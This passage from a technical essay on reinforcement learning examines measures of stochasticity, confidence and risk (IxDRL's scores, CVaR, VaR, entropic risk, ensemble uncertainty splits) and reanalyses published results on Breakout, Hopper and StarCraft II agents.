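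The problem will not arise in many tasks, because the score equals 4D − 1 and rises with the spread as long as D stays below 0.5. On the Breakout scale, D exceeds 0.5 only if returns lie more than 5 points from their median on average, and the Breakout agent's returns were concentrated around one value. This analysis relies on the formula as printed. The published code may compute the score differently, which running the three test cases would check before the code is used. The simpler transformation 2D − 1 would also range from −1 to 1 and keep the cases in the right order.

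Averaging over actions is a separate weakness. At the railway crossing, the safe route scores −1 and the short route −0.2, so the state scores −0.6 whichever route the robot takes. (On the Breakout grid, the safe route would score −0.92, because 7.8 lies halfway between two of the fixed values and the algorithm splits the probability between them.) If the robot had eight more safe routes, the state would score −0.92, even if the robot still took the short route every day. The average describes how unpredictable the robot's options are, so the chosen action's score alone is more useful to an operator who wants to know about the trip about to start.

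For models that predict continuous distributions, the toolkit replaces D with a coefficient of variation, usually the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio depends on where the zero of the scale lies. For the short route it is 6/8 = 0.75, but subtracting 7 from every return would raise it to 6 without changing the gamble. For Hopper, Sequeira and Gervasio computed Stochasticity from the world models, which predict the next state and reward. The Hopper score therefore measures uncertainty about the next time step, while the Breakout score measures uncertainty about the whole future return, so comparing the two agents' scores means little.

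### Variance, entropy and quantiles as alternatives

The second and third rows of the table show a limit of Leik's index that is unrelated to the transformation. A coin toss over 0.4 points and a 1% chance of losing 20 points both have D = 0.02, because the average distance from the median is 0.2 in both. The standard deviation is ten times as large for the second, because squaring gives more weight to large deviations. This is a strong argument for using the variance or its square root if the operator worries about rare accidents.

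Luo found that when agents are trained to keep the variance of their returns low, the squaring in the variance makes learning unstable and sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Luo proposes using the Gini deviation instead, which is half the average absolute difference between two independent returns. It is 1.8 for the short route and 5 for an even toss between −10 and 10. The instability in training does not matter for a score that an operator only reads, and the standard deviation, unlike the variance, is in the same units as the return.

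Entropy is a poor measure of stochasticity in outcomes because it depends only on the probabilities, so a coin toss between 7.6 and 8 has the same entropy as one between −10 and 10. The distance between two quantiles does use the values, but it leaves out everything outside the chosen range. The distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles is 20 for the short route, but 0 when the bad ending has a probability of 1%. The distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles is 0 even for the short route.

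All these measures treat good and bad surprises alike. A route that brings 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise has the same spread as the short route. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving agent that measures chance as the variance within the lower tail of the return, and only for the action the agent has selected. This excludes good surprises and avoids averaging over actions, but it can miss a disaster of constant size. In the worst 10% of trips on the short route, the return is always −10, so the variance within that tail is zero. It is above zero only if the tail is wide enough to include some ordinary trips. Tail averages such as conditional value at risk do not have this defect.

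### What a learned distribution mixes together

IxDRL's developers describe Stochasticity as a measure of the environment's chance. The distribution from which they compute it contains other things as well.

One source of chance in returns is the randomness of the agent's own later choices. Luo counts it together with random rewards and transitions, and *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists the same three sources. Suppose nothing in the city is random, and the robot drives down a street towards the corner where one turning delivers the parcel (8) and the other ends in the canal (−10). If it picks a turning at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the one that delivers the parcel, it ends in the canal on 5% of its trips. The return from the start of the street then has a standard deviation of 3.9. An operator could remove all of this spread by switching off the random choices.

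The algorithm determines whether the prediction includes such randomness. In the equation for Z, the next action comes from the policy, and actor-critic algorithms typically train on actions drawn from it. Distributional Q-learning, which was used to train the Breakout agent, assumes the agent will take the best action at every later step. Its predictions leave out the random moves of an ε-greedy policy, so an agent that still makes them has more variable returns than its Stochasticity score suggests.

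Outcomes also count as chance when the agent lacks the information to predict them. Suppose the bad endings at the crossing are caused by trains that run to a timetable. A robot with a clock and the timetable could predict these endings, but to a robot with neither, they are random and will remain so however much it drives, unless someone adds the missing information to its state.

The third ingredient is error in the estimate. *ADDQ* (2025) shows this in a simple bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random payoffs. The variance of the learned distribution estimates the true variance, with an error that comes from limited data and shrinks as the number of samples grows. The estimate can be too low or too high. A robot that has made five smooth trips may predict no spread at all. In a state it has never visited, its network may still give all 51 values about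 the same probability, as it usually does before training, and IxDRL's score is then close to 0.96. An operator could easily mistake this lack of data for real randomness in the outcomes.

The grid itself also adds spread to the estimated distribution. Each time the algorithm divides a value's probability between two neighbours 0.4 apart, it increases the variance by up to 0.04, and later updates pass most of that increase back to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, the total can reach 0.04/(1 − 0.99²) = 2.0, so a completely predictable task could show a standard deviation of up to 1.4 on the Breakout scale. A finer grid reduces this effect.

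### Separating chance from lack of experience

With enough data, the variance of a learned distribution settles at a value that reflects chance. Until then, as *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out, a single distribution doesn't show how much of its spread comes from inexperience. The usual remedy is an ensemble of networks that each predict a distribution. If they all predict the same wide distribution, the spread is probably due to chance. If each predicts a narrow distribution centered on a different value, the agent lacks experience.

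Carrasco-Davis and colleagues start from formulas that Clements and colleagues proposed in 2020. Let θ(τ,i) be the return that network i predicts for quantile τ. Then

chance = variance over τ of the networks' average prediction

lack of experience = average over τ of the variance between the networks

and the two add up to the variance of all the predictions together. Take two networks with four quantiles each. If both predict (−10, 10, 10, 10), chance is 75 and lack of experience 0. If one predicts −10 throughout and the other 10 throughout, chance is 0 and lack of experience 100.

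*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) uses a slightly different pair of formulas for agents that control local power grids. It measures lack of experience as the average squared distance of the predicted distributions from their common centre, which gives the same figure as the older method. For chance, however, it averages the variances of the predicted distributions.

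The two methods agree in the clear cases above but differ in mixed ones. Suppose one network predicts (−10, 10, 10, 10) and the other predicts 10 throughout, so only the first predicts that the route can end badly. Both methods attribute 25 to lack of experience. The older formula attributes 18.75 to chance, because it averages the predictions into (0, 10, 10, 10), a distribution that neither network predicted. Zhang's attributes 37.5 to chance, the average of 75, which would be right if the first network were correct, and 0, which would be right if the second were. Zhang's figure is easier to interpret, but its two parts no longer add up to the total variance, which is 43.75.

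Like Familiarity, both methods fail if the networks all make the same error, for instance if they all predict a guaranteed return of 10 after five smooth trips. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues give the extreme example of networks that start out identical and so always make the same predictions. They solve this by adding the squared distance between the average prediction and the training target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The first bad trip would then add (−10 − 10)² = 400 to the robot's measured lack of experience.

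This correction makes the estimate include chance again. For a robot that has correctly learned a mean of 8, the correction is still 4 on a good trip and 324 on a bad one, and its average over many trips is 36, the variance of the short route. The correction can also be computed only after the outcome is known, which is too late to warn about the action that produced it. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues designed it to choose which past steps an agent should study again. They rank the steps by ½ log(1 + E/A), where E is the corrected estimate and A is the estimate of chance, so that noisy steps, from which the agent can learn little, rank lower.

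The separation works for that purpose. In a test with five actions that all paid 2 on average but differed in noise, a standard method that ranks steps by prediction error kept returning to the noisiest action. The new ranking did almost as well as an ideal ranking based on each estimate's true error. On 57 Atari games, an ensemble of ten that used the new ranking reached a higher median score than an otherwise identical ensemble that ranked steps by prediction error. Faster learning shows only that the ranking is good enough on average over millions of steps. This is indirect evidence for an operator, who needs the estimate to be right at a particular moment.

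In simulations, the estimate of chance rose when Zhang made the grid's environment noisier. The networks in the ensemble disagreed more when the agent met unfamiliar conditions, such as household electricity use from London or falsified sensor readings. This disagreement ranked an unfamiliar case above a familiar one about 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the ensemble, which was little better than the 97% to 98% that simple statistical detectors achieved. But it was a much better guide to harm. Its rank correlation with the reward that the agent lost in unfamiliar conditions was 0.61, while the simple detectors' correlations were slightly negative. Many unfamiliar situations are harmless, and a detector that only measures how unusual the input is cannot pick out the harmful ones.

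These figures call for some caution. Zhang's training objective rewards the networks for differing from each other, so part of their disagreement reflects a setting the designer chose. Zhang also found that the raw scores of separately trained ensembles are not comparable and had to set a new alarm threshold for each one. Finally, the experiments test each estimate under the condition expected to raise it. Showing that the two estimates are separate would also require checking that the estimate of chance stays level when conditions are unfamiliar but no noisier.

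Researchers have not settled on one formula even for disagreement between the networks. The driving agent's designers considered comparing the networks' whole distributions or only their estimates of the worst outcomes. The second formula suits an operator better if the networks disagree mostly about how well a good trip would go.

### Entropy, evenness and IxDRL's Confidence

Action stochasticity is simpler to measure than outcome stochasticity, because a policy with explicit probabilities provides everything the formula needs. The standard measure is the entropy

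H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

which is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and log n if it chooses evenly among n actions. Dividing by log n gives Pielou's evenness index J, which comes from ecology, where it describes how evenly a community's members are spread over its species. J lies between 0 and 1. IxDRL's Confidence is

C = 1 − 2J

so it is 1 for an agent that always takes the same action and −1 for an even choice.

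For the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.347 + 0.350 + 0.046 = 0.742. Dividing by log 3 = 1.099 gives J = 0.676, and Confidence is −0.35. For 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.112, J is 0.102 and Confidence is 0.80. At the railway crossing, Confidence is 0.43 for the ε-greedy robot, which takes the short route 95% of the time, and −0.99 for the Boltzmann robot, which takes it 55% of the time.

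Dividing by log n puts all agents on the same scale, but it makes the score depend on actions that the agent never takes. A robot that chooses between two turnings with equal probability has a Confidence of −1 if those are its only actions. If it also has 98 other actions that it never takes, its Confidence is 0.70. Duplicate actions can lower the score. In Breakout, the agent can move left, move right, do nothing or press "fire", which only launches the ball. While the ball is in play, an agent that puts all its probability on keeping the paddle still may split it evenly between doing nothing and pressing "fire", which gives a Confidence of 0.

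The formula also requires a policy with action probabilities, but the Breakout agent learned only values. The result can depend on how those values are converted to probabilities. Confidence is 1 everywhere if the agent is assumed to always take the best action, but it depends on the temperature under a Boltzmann policy.

For continuous actions, such as Hopper's torques, Sequeira and Gervasio replace J with another entropy-based coefficient of dispersion. Plain entropy is unsuitable because, for a continuous quantity, it changes with the unit of measurement and can be negative. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 has an entropy of 1.42, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an entropy of −0.88.

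### When a random choice matters

Low Confidence can mean that the actions are equally good. Sequeira and Gervasio found that Hopper's Confidence in controlling its foot joint was lowest in mid-air, where the foot has little effect. In some games, the best policy is to choose each action with equal probability. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player has a Confidence of −1 in every round, because an opponent could exploit any preference.

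Randomness in action choice can also indicate a problem. The agent may be inexperienced, or its situation may resemble two others in which different actions were right. The action probabilities look the same in all these cases.

If the agent has also learned action values, an observer can calculate what its randomness costs:

Σ π(a|s) [max Q(s,·) − Q(s,a)]

This is the return that the agent expects to lose by not always taking the action it values most. For the Boltzmann robot at the crossing, it is 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. For an ε-greedy robot at the corner by the canal, it is 0.05 × 18 = 0.9. The second robot's expected loss is ten times as large, although its Confidence is 0.43 and the first robot's is −0.99. An alarm based on low Confidence alone would therefore flag the crossing instead of the canal corner. The calculation is only as accurate as the agent's value estimates, so it does not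 detect an agent that is undecided because it has too little experience. Detecting that requires a separate measure, such as disagreement within an ensemble.

Like IxDRL's substitute for Riskiness, Confidence depends on α, the weight of the entropy bonus in training. At the crossing, the ideal policy has a Confidence of almost exactly 1 when α is 0.01, −0.05 when α is 0.1, and −0.99 when α is 1.

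Some algorithms adjust α automatically during training, including the version of soft actor-critic that *RE-SAC* (2026), a paper on controlling bus fleets, uses as a baseline. These algorithms typically raise or lower α until the policy's average entropy reaches a target, so the designer has largely fixed the agent's average Confidence in advance. Comparing the averages of two such agents therefore mostly compares their targets. Differences in one agent's Confidence between moments can still be informative, because the target doesn't determine when the agent acts more or less randomly.

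An agent can explore without a random policy. During training, Zhang's agent compares a set of candidate actions and adds a bonus to those on which its networks disagree. Its policy deterministically outputs a single action, so the policy's entropy would not reflect this exploration.

Designers often remove the randomness after training by having the agent always take its most probable action. The network still outputs probabilities, so a program can still compute Confidence. A low score may then indicate a close decision, but the agent will make the same choice every time it returns to that state.

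## How much risk a policy takes over a whole episode

The scores described so far each apply to a single moment. An operator deciding whether to trust an agent with a job needs a score for a whole episode, meaning one complete run of the task. Averaging the scores over the episode does not provide this, because average Riskiness mostly describes where the agent went.

Suppose a delivery robot works beside a canal. Every day it passes ten corners where the gap between the correct turn and the wrong one is 18, and it always takes the correct turn. A second robot has only the railway junction on its round, where the gap is 0.2, and it always takes the short route. The first robot has a much higher average Riskiness but never has an accident, while the second has one on about one trip in ten.

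Measuring risk-taking requires comparing the outcomes of the action the agent chose with those of the actions it passed over. At the canal corner, the first robot takes a turning that is certain to return 8, and no other turning has a better worst case. At the junction, the second robot's choice can return −10, while the safe route would have returned 7.8. The robot accepts a worst case that is 17.8 lower for a mean that is 0.2 higher. IxDRL's Stochasticity doesn't capture this trade either, because it averages over all actions.

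Such trades may be rare within an episode. Luo observes that many tasks call for caution in only some states, and so trains a policy that mixes an ordinary part with an adjustable one. If the junction is one step out of 200, the other 199 dominate any average over steps, but a crash there still lowers the episode's return. Researchers therefore usually measure a policy's risk from the return.

### Variance, value at risk, CVaR and entropic risk

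The variance of the return, its average squared distance from the mean, counts good surprises as well as bad ones, so researchers also use measures of the lower tail. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, define value at risk (VaR) at level α as

VaR = the smallest z for which F(z) ≥ α

where F(z) is the probability that the return is at most z. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return in the worst share α of cases. For the short route, it equals 10 − 2/α whenever α is at least 0.1.

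The entropic risk measure weights all returns exponentially instead of cutting off a tail. Fei and Xu (2022), in *Cascaded Gaps*, write it as

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

where G is the return. A negative β makes the agent averse to risk and a positive β makes it seek risk. Near zero, the measure is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance.

| Measure | Short route | Safe route | Better route |
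|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 7.8 | Short |
| Variance | 36 | 0 | Safe |
| VaR at 10% | −10 | 7.8 | Safe |
| VaR at 20% | 10 | 7.8 | Short |
| CVaR at 10% | −10 | 7.8 | Safe |
| CVaR at 20% | 0 | 7.8 | Safe |
| Entropic, β = −0.1 | 5.06 | 7.8 | Safe |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 9.10 | 7.8 | Short |

VaR flips between α = 10% and α = 20% because it is a single point of the distribution. Once α exceeds the probability of the bad ending, VaR is the same whether that ending returns −10 or −10,000. VaR can also mislead an operator who adds up the risks of a fleet. Suppose each of two robots independently has a 9% chance of crashing and returning −10, and otherwise returns 10. The VaR at 10% is 10 for each robot, but the chance that at least one crashes is 17%, so the VaR of their combined return is 0 rather than 20. The CVaR of a combined return is never worse than the sum of the individual CVaRs,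 which is one reason Gagne and Dayan favour it.

Published CVaR figures don't all use the same formula, so it helps to check which one a paper uses. Gagne and Dayan average the returns strictly below the VaR, a formula they restrict to continuous distributions. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, average the returns at or below it. For the short route at 20%, the correct value is 0, but the first formula gives −10 and the second gives 8. Gagne and Dayan's separate formula for discrete returns gives the correct value.

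Entropic risk has a different drawback, because the effect of a given β depends on the units of reward. With β = −0.01, the robot still takes the short route, because it switches to the safe one at about −0.0105. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves β unchanged, the robot takes the safe route.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its attitude

An ordinary agent maximises the mean return, so the spread of returns does not affect its choices. A route that returns 10 on 999 trips and −990 on the thousandth has a mean of 9, so the agent would take it over any route with a lower mean. An operator who sees such an agent gamble should therefore check the reward function before suspecting a preference for risk.

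One could measure an agent's attitude to risk by varying the return of the safe route and noting the return at which the robot switches. An agent that maximises the mean switches at 8, one with an entropic β of −0.1 at 5.06, and one that maximises CVaR at 10% only at −10. The test works only if the agent has learned the new return each time; otherwise the switching point reflects outdated estimates.

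Gagne and Dayan tried to infer attitudes to risk from choices alone, using data from 792 people who had each made 200 pairs of choices for small rewards. A model with CVaR described 40% of the participants better than a model based on the mean, and many of these participants had an estimated α below 0.2, which is strong aversion to risk. In simulations, Gagne and Dayan generated choices from a cautious model and then fitted a risk-neutral one, which wrongly indicated slow learning and a habit of repeating earlier choices. A cautious chooser can look stubborn because it stays with a familiar option when the alternative is more uncertain. They acknowledge that their α also combines aversion to chance with aversion to the unknown. Anyone who infers a trained agent's attitude to risk from its behaviour faces the same ambiguities.

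### Domain risk and policy risk at the junction

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues distinguish between domain risk and policy risk. This distinction might separate the danger of a place from the risk that an agent takes there. Domain risk fits the example well because it covers the bad ending of the short route but not the safe route, whose outcome is certain.

Policy risk is a sensible concept at the canal corner, where it includes driving into the canal but not delivering the parcel. At the junction it includes both routes, so it can't be used to distinguish a robot that gambles from a cautious one.

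The definition also fails for a robot that chooses between the routes at random. It compares the outcomes that the policy can produce in a state with those that it cannot. A random robot can produce every outcome at the junction, so there is nothing to compare, and the policy risk disappears even though the robot still crashes. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues define a policy as one fixed action per state, which excludes this case, but many trained agents do choose at random.

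The problem at the junction comes from comparing single outcomes when the choice is between distributions of outcomes. Only the safe route is worse when judged by its mean, and only the short route is worse when judged by CVaR at 10%. Domain risk is still useful for listing what can go wrong, but describing the agent's risk-taking requires one of the measures in the table.

### Evaluating policies by more than the mean

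Researchers usually evaluate a policy by running it many times and reporting the mean return. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024) propose also reporting "policy reproducibility", or how similar the returns are across these runs. They measure it with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the returns from their median. They combine the mean and the MAD into a lower confidence bound, mean − w × MAD, where the user chooses the weight w.

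The experiments covered four algorithms and two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, with noise added to the actions, observations, rewards, starting positions or network weights. Each policy ran 256 times. Two of the algorithms, soft actor-critic and TD3, learn action values. The other two are evolution strategies, which try random changes to the network's weights and shift the weights towards changes that raise the return of the whole episode. One of them, R-ES, also rewards a small spread in returns.

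On Ant with noisy actions, soft actor-critic had a higher mean return than R-ES (6,752 against 4,790), but also a higher MAD (119 against 0.55). From these figures, R-ES has the better combined score once w exceeds about 17. Flageat and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with w = 2,000. That value makes R-ES's advantage look overwhelming and is of little help to a user who is moderately concerned about consistency.

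The paper concludes that evolution strategies give more reproducible policies under every kind of noise. Its HalfCheetah results don't support this for plain evolution strategies, which had a higher MAD than TD3 in four of the five conditions. R-ES roughly matched or beat TD3 in all five.

The larger problem is that MAD does not capture the dangers that matter most to an operator. Flageat and colleagues chose it because outliers barely affect it, but those outliers are often the accidents. Their introduction describes a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest. If each result has a fixed return, the median is the return for a superb breakfast, more than half of the mornings lie at distance zero from it, and the MAD is 0. The short route across the railway also has a MAD of 0, so the lower confidence bound ranks it above the safe route for every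 w.

Chan and colleagues had already dealt with this by reporting two figures for runs of a fixed policy. The distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles measures ordinary spread, and CVaR measures the lower tail. In their tests on simulated robots and 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. Later evaluations have adopted parts of the scheme. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks algorithms for epidemic control partly by dispersion and CVaR, and *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to repeated runs of trained cyber-defence agents.

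Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, look at safety costs instead of returns. In their navigation tasks, a simulated robot moves among hazards and incurs a cost for every violation, with a budget of 25 per episode. Usually, only the mean cost must stay within the budget. A policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten meets this requirement with a mean of 10, although its worst 10% of episodes average 100.

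They ran policies from five standard safety algorithms for 100 episodes each. The average cost of the worst ten episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The title fits only part of this evidence, because the mean cost alone would have revealed a violation in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task that they report. In the ninth, the mean cost was within the budget at 19, but the worst ten episodes averaged 139. That policy also achieved little of its task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three other algorithms.

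Their further experiments are more relevant to risk-taking because they show whether a safer policy was available at a similar return. On HalfCheetah, where the cost counts the steps spent above a speed limit, one standard algorithm averaged a return of 3,146 with a tail cost of 581, while another method returned 2,868 with a tail cost of 0. The first algorithm's risk was therefore avoidable with a return about 9% lower.

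In navigation, Tetteh and Fleming found no such alternative. They tried four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs, and on the main task the return fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above roughly 130. A large tail cost there may reflect the task, or the limits of current training methods, more than the policy. When they varied the number of hazards, the tail cost rose from 41 with one hazard to 397 with sixteen, though they trained only one agent per setting and the result for two hazards did not fit the trend.

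### Disasters too rare for the test

All of these figures come from a limited number of test episodes, so they can miss rare disasters. If a disaster happens in 1 of 1,000 episodes, the probability that 100 test episodes contain none is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. With the 256 runs that Flageat and colleagues used, the probability is still 77%. An evaluator needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

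CVaR does not solve this problem. The earlier route, which returns 10 on 999 trips in 1,000 and −990 on the other, has a true CVaR at 10% of exactly 0. A test of 100 episodes cannot produce an estimate near 0, because it gives 10 if no disaster occurs and −90 if one does.

The estimate is rough even for a common accident. On the short route, 100 test trips contain ten crashes on average, but the number varies from test to test. With seven crashes, the worst ten trips include three good ones and the estimate is −4, while with ten or more crashes it is −10. Every error therefore makes the policy look safer than it is. The estimate averages about −7.6 instead of −10, and about one test in five gives −4 or better. Tetteh and Fleming list the small number of tail episodes as a limitation of their work. *RAMAC* (2025), which trains cautious agents from recorded data, reports CVaR at 10% from 30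 to 60 episodes, so each tail contains three to six episodes.

Research on safe reinforcement learning has also concentrated on frequent dangers. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues identified 178 risk factors in the 72 papers they examined. Only four factors had a probability between 1% and 10%, and none had a lower probability, although the researchers could not assign a frequency to 35 of the factors.

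*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard testing is so inefficient at finding rare catastrophes that it can create a false sense of safety. It proposes adversarial testing, which deliberately searches for situations in which the agent fails. This does not show how often those failures will happen in normal use, so an evaluator who wants a CVaR still has to estimate how likely such situations are.

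### When the whole episode and the single step disagree

An operator monitoring an agent might want to recompute CVaR at every step from the agent's current state, but the results can contradict the CVaR of the whole episode.

Gagne and Dayan give an example with α = 0.1. An agent's first move returns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a state B. In B it can accept a certain 0, or gamble on a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, a plan to accept the 0 has a CVaR of 0, because the worst 10% of episodes are those that reach B. A plan to gamble has a higher CVaR, (0.01 × −2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 0.7. But in B, the gamble has a CVaR of −2 and the certain outcome still has a CVaR of 0, so an agent that recomputes its CVaR there accepts the 0 instead of gambling as planned.

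Both calculations are correct, but one measures risk over all trips and the other measures it from the current state. A fleet manager who cares about the worst 10% of all trips should let the agent gamble. A passenger already in B doesn't benefit from the trips that went well, and may reasonably want the certain outcome. An alarm based on the current state warns against the gamble, and if a human operator always follows it, the fleet's CVaR falls from 0.7 to 0.

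There are two ways to make the decisions consistent. The agent can commit at the start and adjust α as events unfold. In the example, α rises to 1 in B because all of B is already in the worst 10%. Or the agent can use a nested measure, which works backwards from the end and applies CVaR at each step to the CVaR of the next. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that nested measures are consistent over time but hard to interpret, unlike a measure of the whole return.

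Nesting can also make an agent extremely cautious, because the agent plans for bad luck at every step. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that three more unlucky events after B, each with probability 0.1, lead to a return of −5. At the start, the chance of that return is 1 in 10,000, but the nested CVaR of the first move is still −5, so the agent prefers a different move that is certain to return −4. An operator who sees such an agent labelled "CVaR at 10%" would badly misjudge how much it gives up to avoid a remote danger.

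Entropic risk avoids the conflict when later rewards are not discounted. Fei and Xu give its step-by-step form:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))]

where r(s,a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. Because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, working backwards with this equation gives exactly the entropic risk of the whole return. The price is a parameter that is hard to explain. An operator can say whether the average of the worst 10% of trips is acceptable, but would struggle to say whether β should be −0.1 or −0.01.

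## Measurements on trained agents in games and simulated robots

Sequeira and Gervasio computed IxDRL's scores for three agents and recorded 1,000 runs of each. They deliberately did not train the agents as well as they could have, so the recordings include failures as well as successes.

The Breakout agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and loses a life when it misses the ball. The Hopper robot must hop forward without falling. The StarCraft II agent must destroy a command centre at the far end of a map. On the way, it can defeat the guards of two side buildings to win reinforcements. The reinforcements may be siege tanks or Banshees, which are attack aircraft that can fly over obstacles and can't be shot down by the centre's defenders.

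| Agent | Algorithm | Scores per time step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Distributional Q-learning | 6 (all but Familiarity) | 110 ± 143 points |
| Hopper | World models with soft actor-critic | 10 (all seven, plus Confidence for each of three joints) | Reward of 3,415 ± 105 |
| StarCraft II | V-trace | 13 (five, plus Confidence and Riskiness for each of four unit types) | Won 36%, lost 25%, ran out of time in 39% |

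The Breakout figure is per life, because each recording ended when the agent lost a life. Few runs scored near the mean. About 30% of runs averaged 328 points, and the rest averaged 19. The agent often cleared most of the wall and then bounced the ball through the empty space in an endless loop.

Agents with higher average scores were not always more competent. The Hopper agent performed very well but had a mean Confidence of −0.8, while the StarCraft II agent won only about a third of its battles and had a mean near 0. Sequeira and Gervasio explain that Breakout and Hopper are repetitive tasks in which the choice of action often matters little. In Breakout, for example, the paddle's position matters only when the ball comes down. The algorithms may also explain part of the difference, since soft actor-critic rewards random action choices.

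Sequeira and Gervasio plot each agent's average Riskiness but draw no conclusion from it. Their most convincing result about single moments is that Hopper's Confidence in controlling its foot joint was lowest in mid-air and rose to about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump. Confidence therefore rose and fell with the importance of the choice during each hop, at least as the researchers interpreted the videos.

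### High Stochasticity in runs without chance

Sequeira and Gervasio report that average Stochasticity was below 0.5 for both Breakout and Hopper, and conclude that the tasks are "very deterministic". Stochasticity is scored from −1 to 1, and a limit of 0.5 is too high to support that conclusion. For example, the delivery robot would score 0.44 if every route open to it ended at −10 on 18% of trips and at 10 on the others. Better evidence is that the Breakout agent's predicted returns lay close to one value and that Hopper's world models predicted little variation in the next step.

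They then grouped the Breakout runs to see whether the scores could distinguish different kinds of play. For each run they averaged each score over time, then measured the distance between every pair of runs and merged similar runs into clusters. The clusters were best separated, by a standard measure, when there were 14. They chose five to illustrate the results because this better balanced the number of clusters against their sizes.

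| Runs | Lives left | Points | Time steps | Sequeira and Gervasio's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 451 | 3.5 ± 0.8 | 12 ± 13 | 248 ± 238 | Early in the game, little progress |
| 226 | 3.7 ± 0.5 | 318 ± 29 | 2,879 ± 1,131 | Early in the game, good progress |
| 70 | 1 ± 0 | 359 ± 0 | 740 ± 0 | Ball breaks through and destroys the wall from above |
| 190 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 29 ± 15 | 332 ± 181 | Late in the game, few bricks left |
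| 63 | 2 ± 0 | 37 ± 0 | 166 ± 0 | Life lost at the lower right, the same way each time |

The cluster of 70 runs had the highest average Stochasticity. In these runs, the agent had opened the wall at both sides, and the ball was bouncing along the top and destroying bricks. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the agent's moves had no effect during this time, so it received different rewards in what seemed to be the same situation.

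However, all 70 runs lasted exactly 740 time steps and ended with 359 points. If chance had affected the ball's path, the totals would almost certainly have differed. The agent was probably replaying the same sequence, so the wide distribution it predicted did not come from randomness in the game. It more likely came from the network's failure to predict which bricks the ball would hit and when. The score is supposed to measure randomness in the environment, but it was highest here.

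An operator who used Stochasticity as an alarm would also have looked at the wrong moments. While the ball is above the wall, the agent cannot lose a life, and the only uncertainty is when bricks will break. This cluster had the highest average Value of the five, so the agent was doing well by its own estimate.

The identical runs also weaken the clustering result. With any numerical summary of the recordings, 70 copies of one sequence would fall in the same cluster, as would the 63 runs that ended at the lower right. The 1,000 recordings therefore contain far fewer than 1,000 independent tests.

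Sequeira and Gervasio found the clusters without using game scores or remaining lives, as they stress, but one of the inputs was Value, which comes from a network trained to predict future reward. It is therefore not surprising that clusters with different Values also had different numbers of points. The clusters differed mainly in Value and Stochasticity, so Riskiness contributed little to telling them apart.

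### Riskiness was highest in the winning battles

The 2022 StarCraft II study by Sequeira and colleagues analysed the same kind of agent and gives figures for Riskiness, which they computed from the gap between the two highest action probabilities. They again clustered 1,000 runs, but this time they compared the scores step by step, using a method that stretches or compresses time so that similar battles of different lengths can match. The best-separated division had eight clusters, but one contained a single run, so they used seven.

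| Course of the battle | Value | Confidence | Riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marines win Banshees, but all the Marines die (3 runs) | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Marines win Banshees, which destroy the command centre | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Marines attack an open command centre, or die at a side building | −0.39 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Marauders attack the centre or a side building and fail | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
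| Marines win siege tanks, then die attacking the other side building | −0.69 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Marines take both side buildings, win siege tanks, then wander | −0.65 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Marauders win siege tanks, then wander | −0.71 | −0.37 | −0.27 |

(Marines and Marauders are two kinds of infantry, one of which the agent has at the start.)

Across the seven clusters, Riskiness and Confidence never differ by more than 0.13, and their correlation is above 0.99. The researchers had expected the two to be similar. An operator who already had the Confidence scores would learn almost nothing more from these Riskiness figures, although averages can hide moments when the two scores diverge.

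A greater concern is that, apart from the cluster with only three runs, Riskiness was highest in the battles where the agent had won aircraft that the defenders could not shoot down and was using them to destroy its target. It was much lower in the battles where the Marauders attacked and failed. On average, an alarm set at 0.3 would sound during the victories but not during those defeats.

The stakes may really be higher in the winning battles. An agent with Banshees can earn the large reward for destroying the command centre, so it might lose a lot of reward by sending them elsewhere, especially as 39% of battles ran out of time. An agent whose tanks are wandering about may have little left to lose. But the score would also be high if the agent had simply practised one order until it almost always gave it. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how much reward a wrong order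 would have lost, which the researchers did not measure.

The study was more successful at showing what the agent had failed to learn. Confidence was high in the orders for Banshees and low in those for siege tanks, and the recordings show the tanks wandering about after the agent had won them. Confidence fell as battles went on, and most successes came in the first half. A developer could reasonably train the agent on more battles with tanks. The result is useful, but it is based on the randomness of the agent's actions, and we can learn little from it about the stakes.

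### Finding the features behind a score

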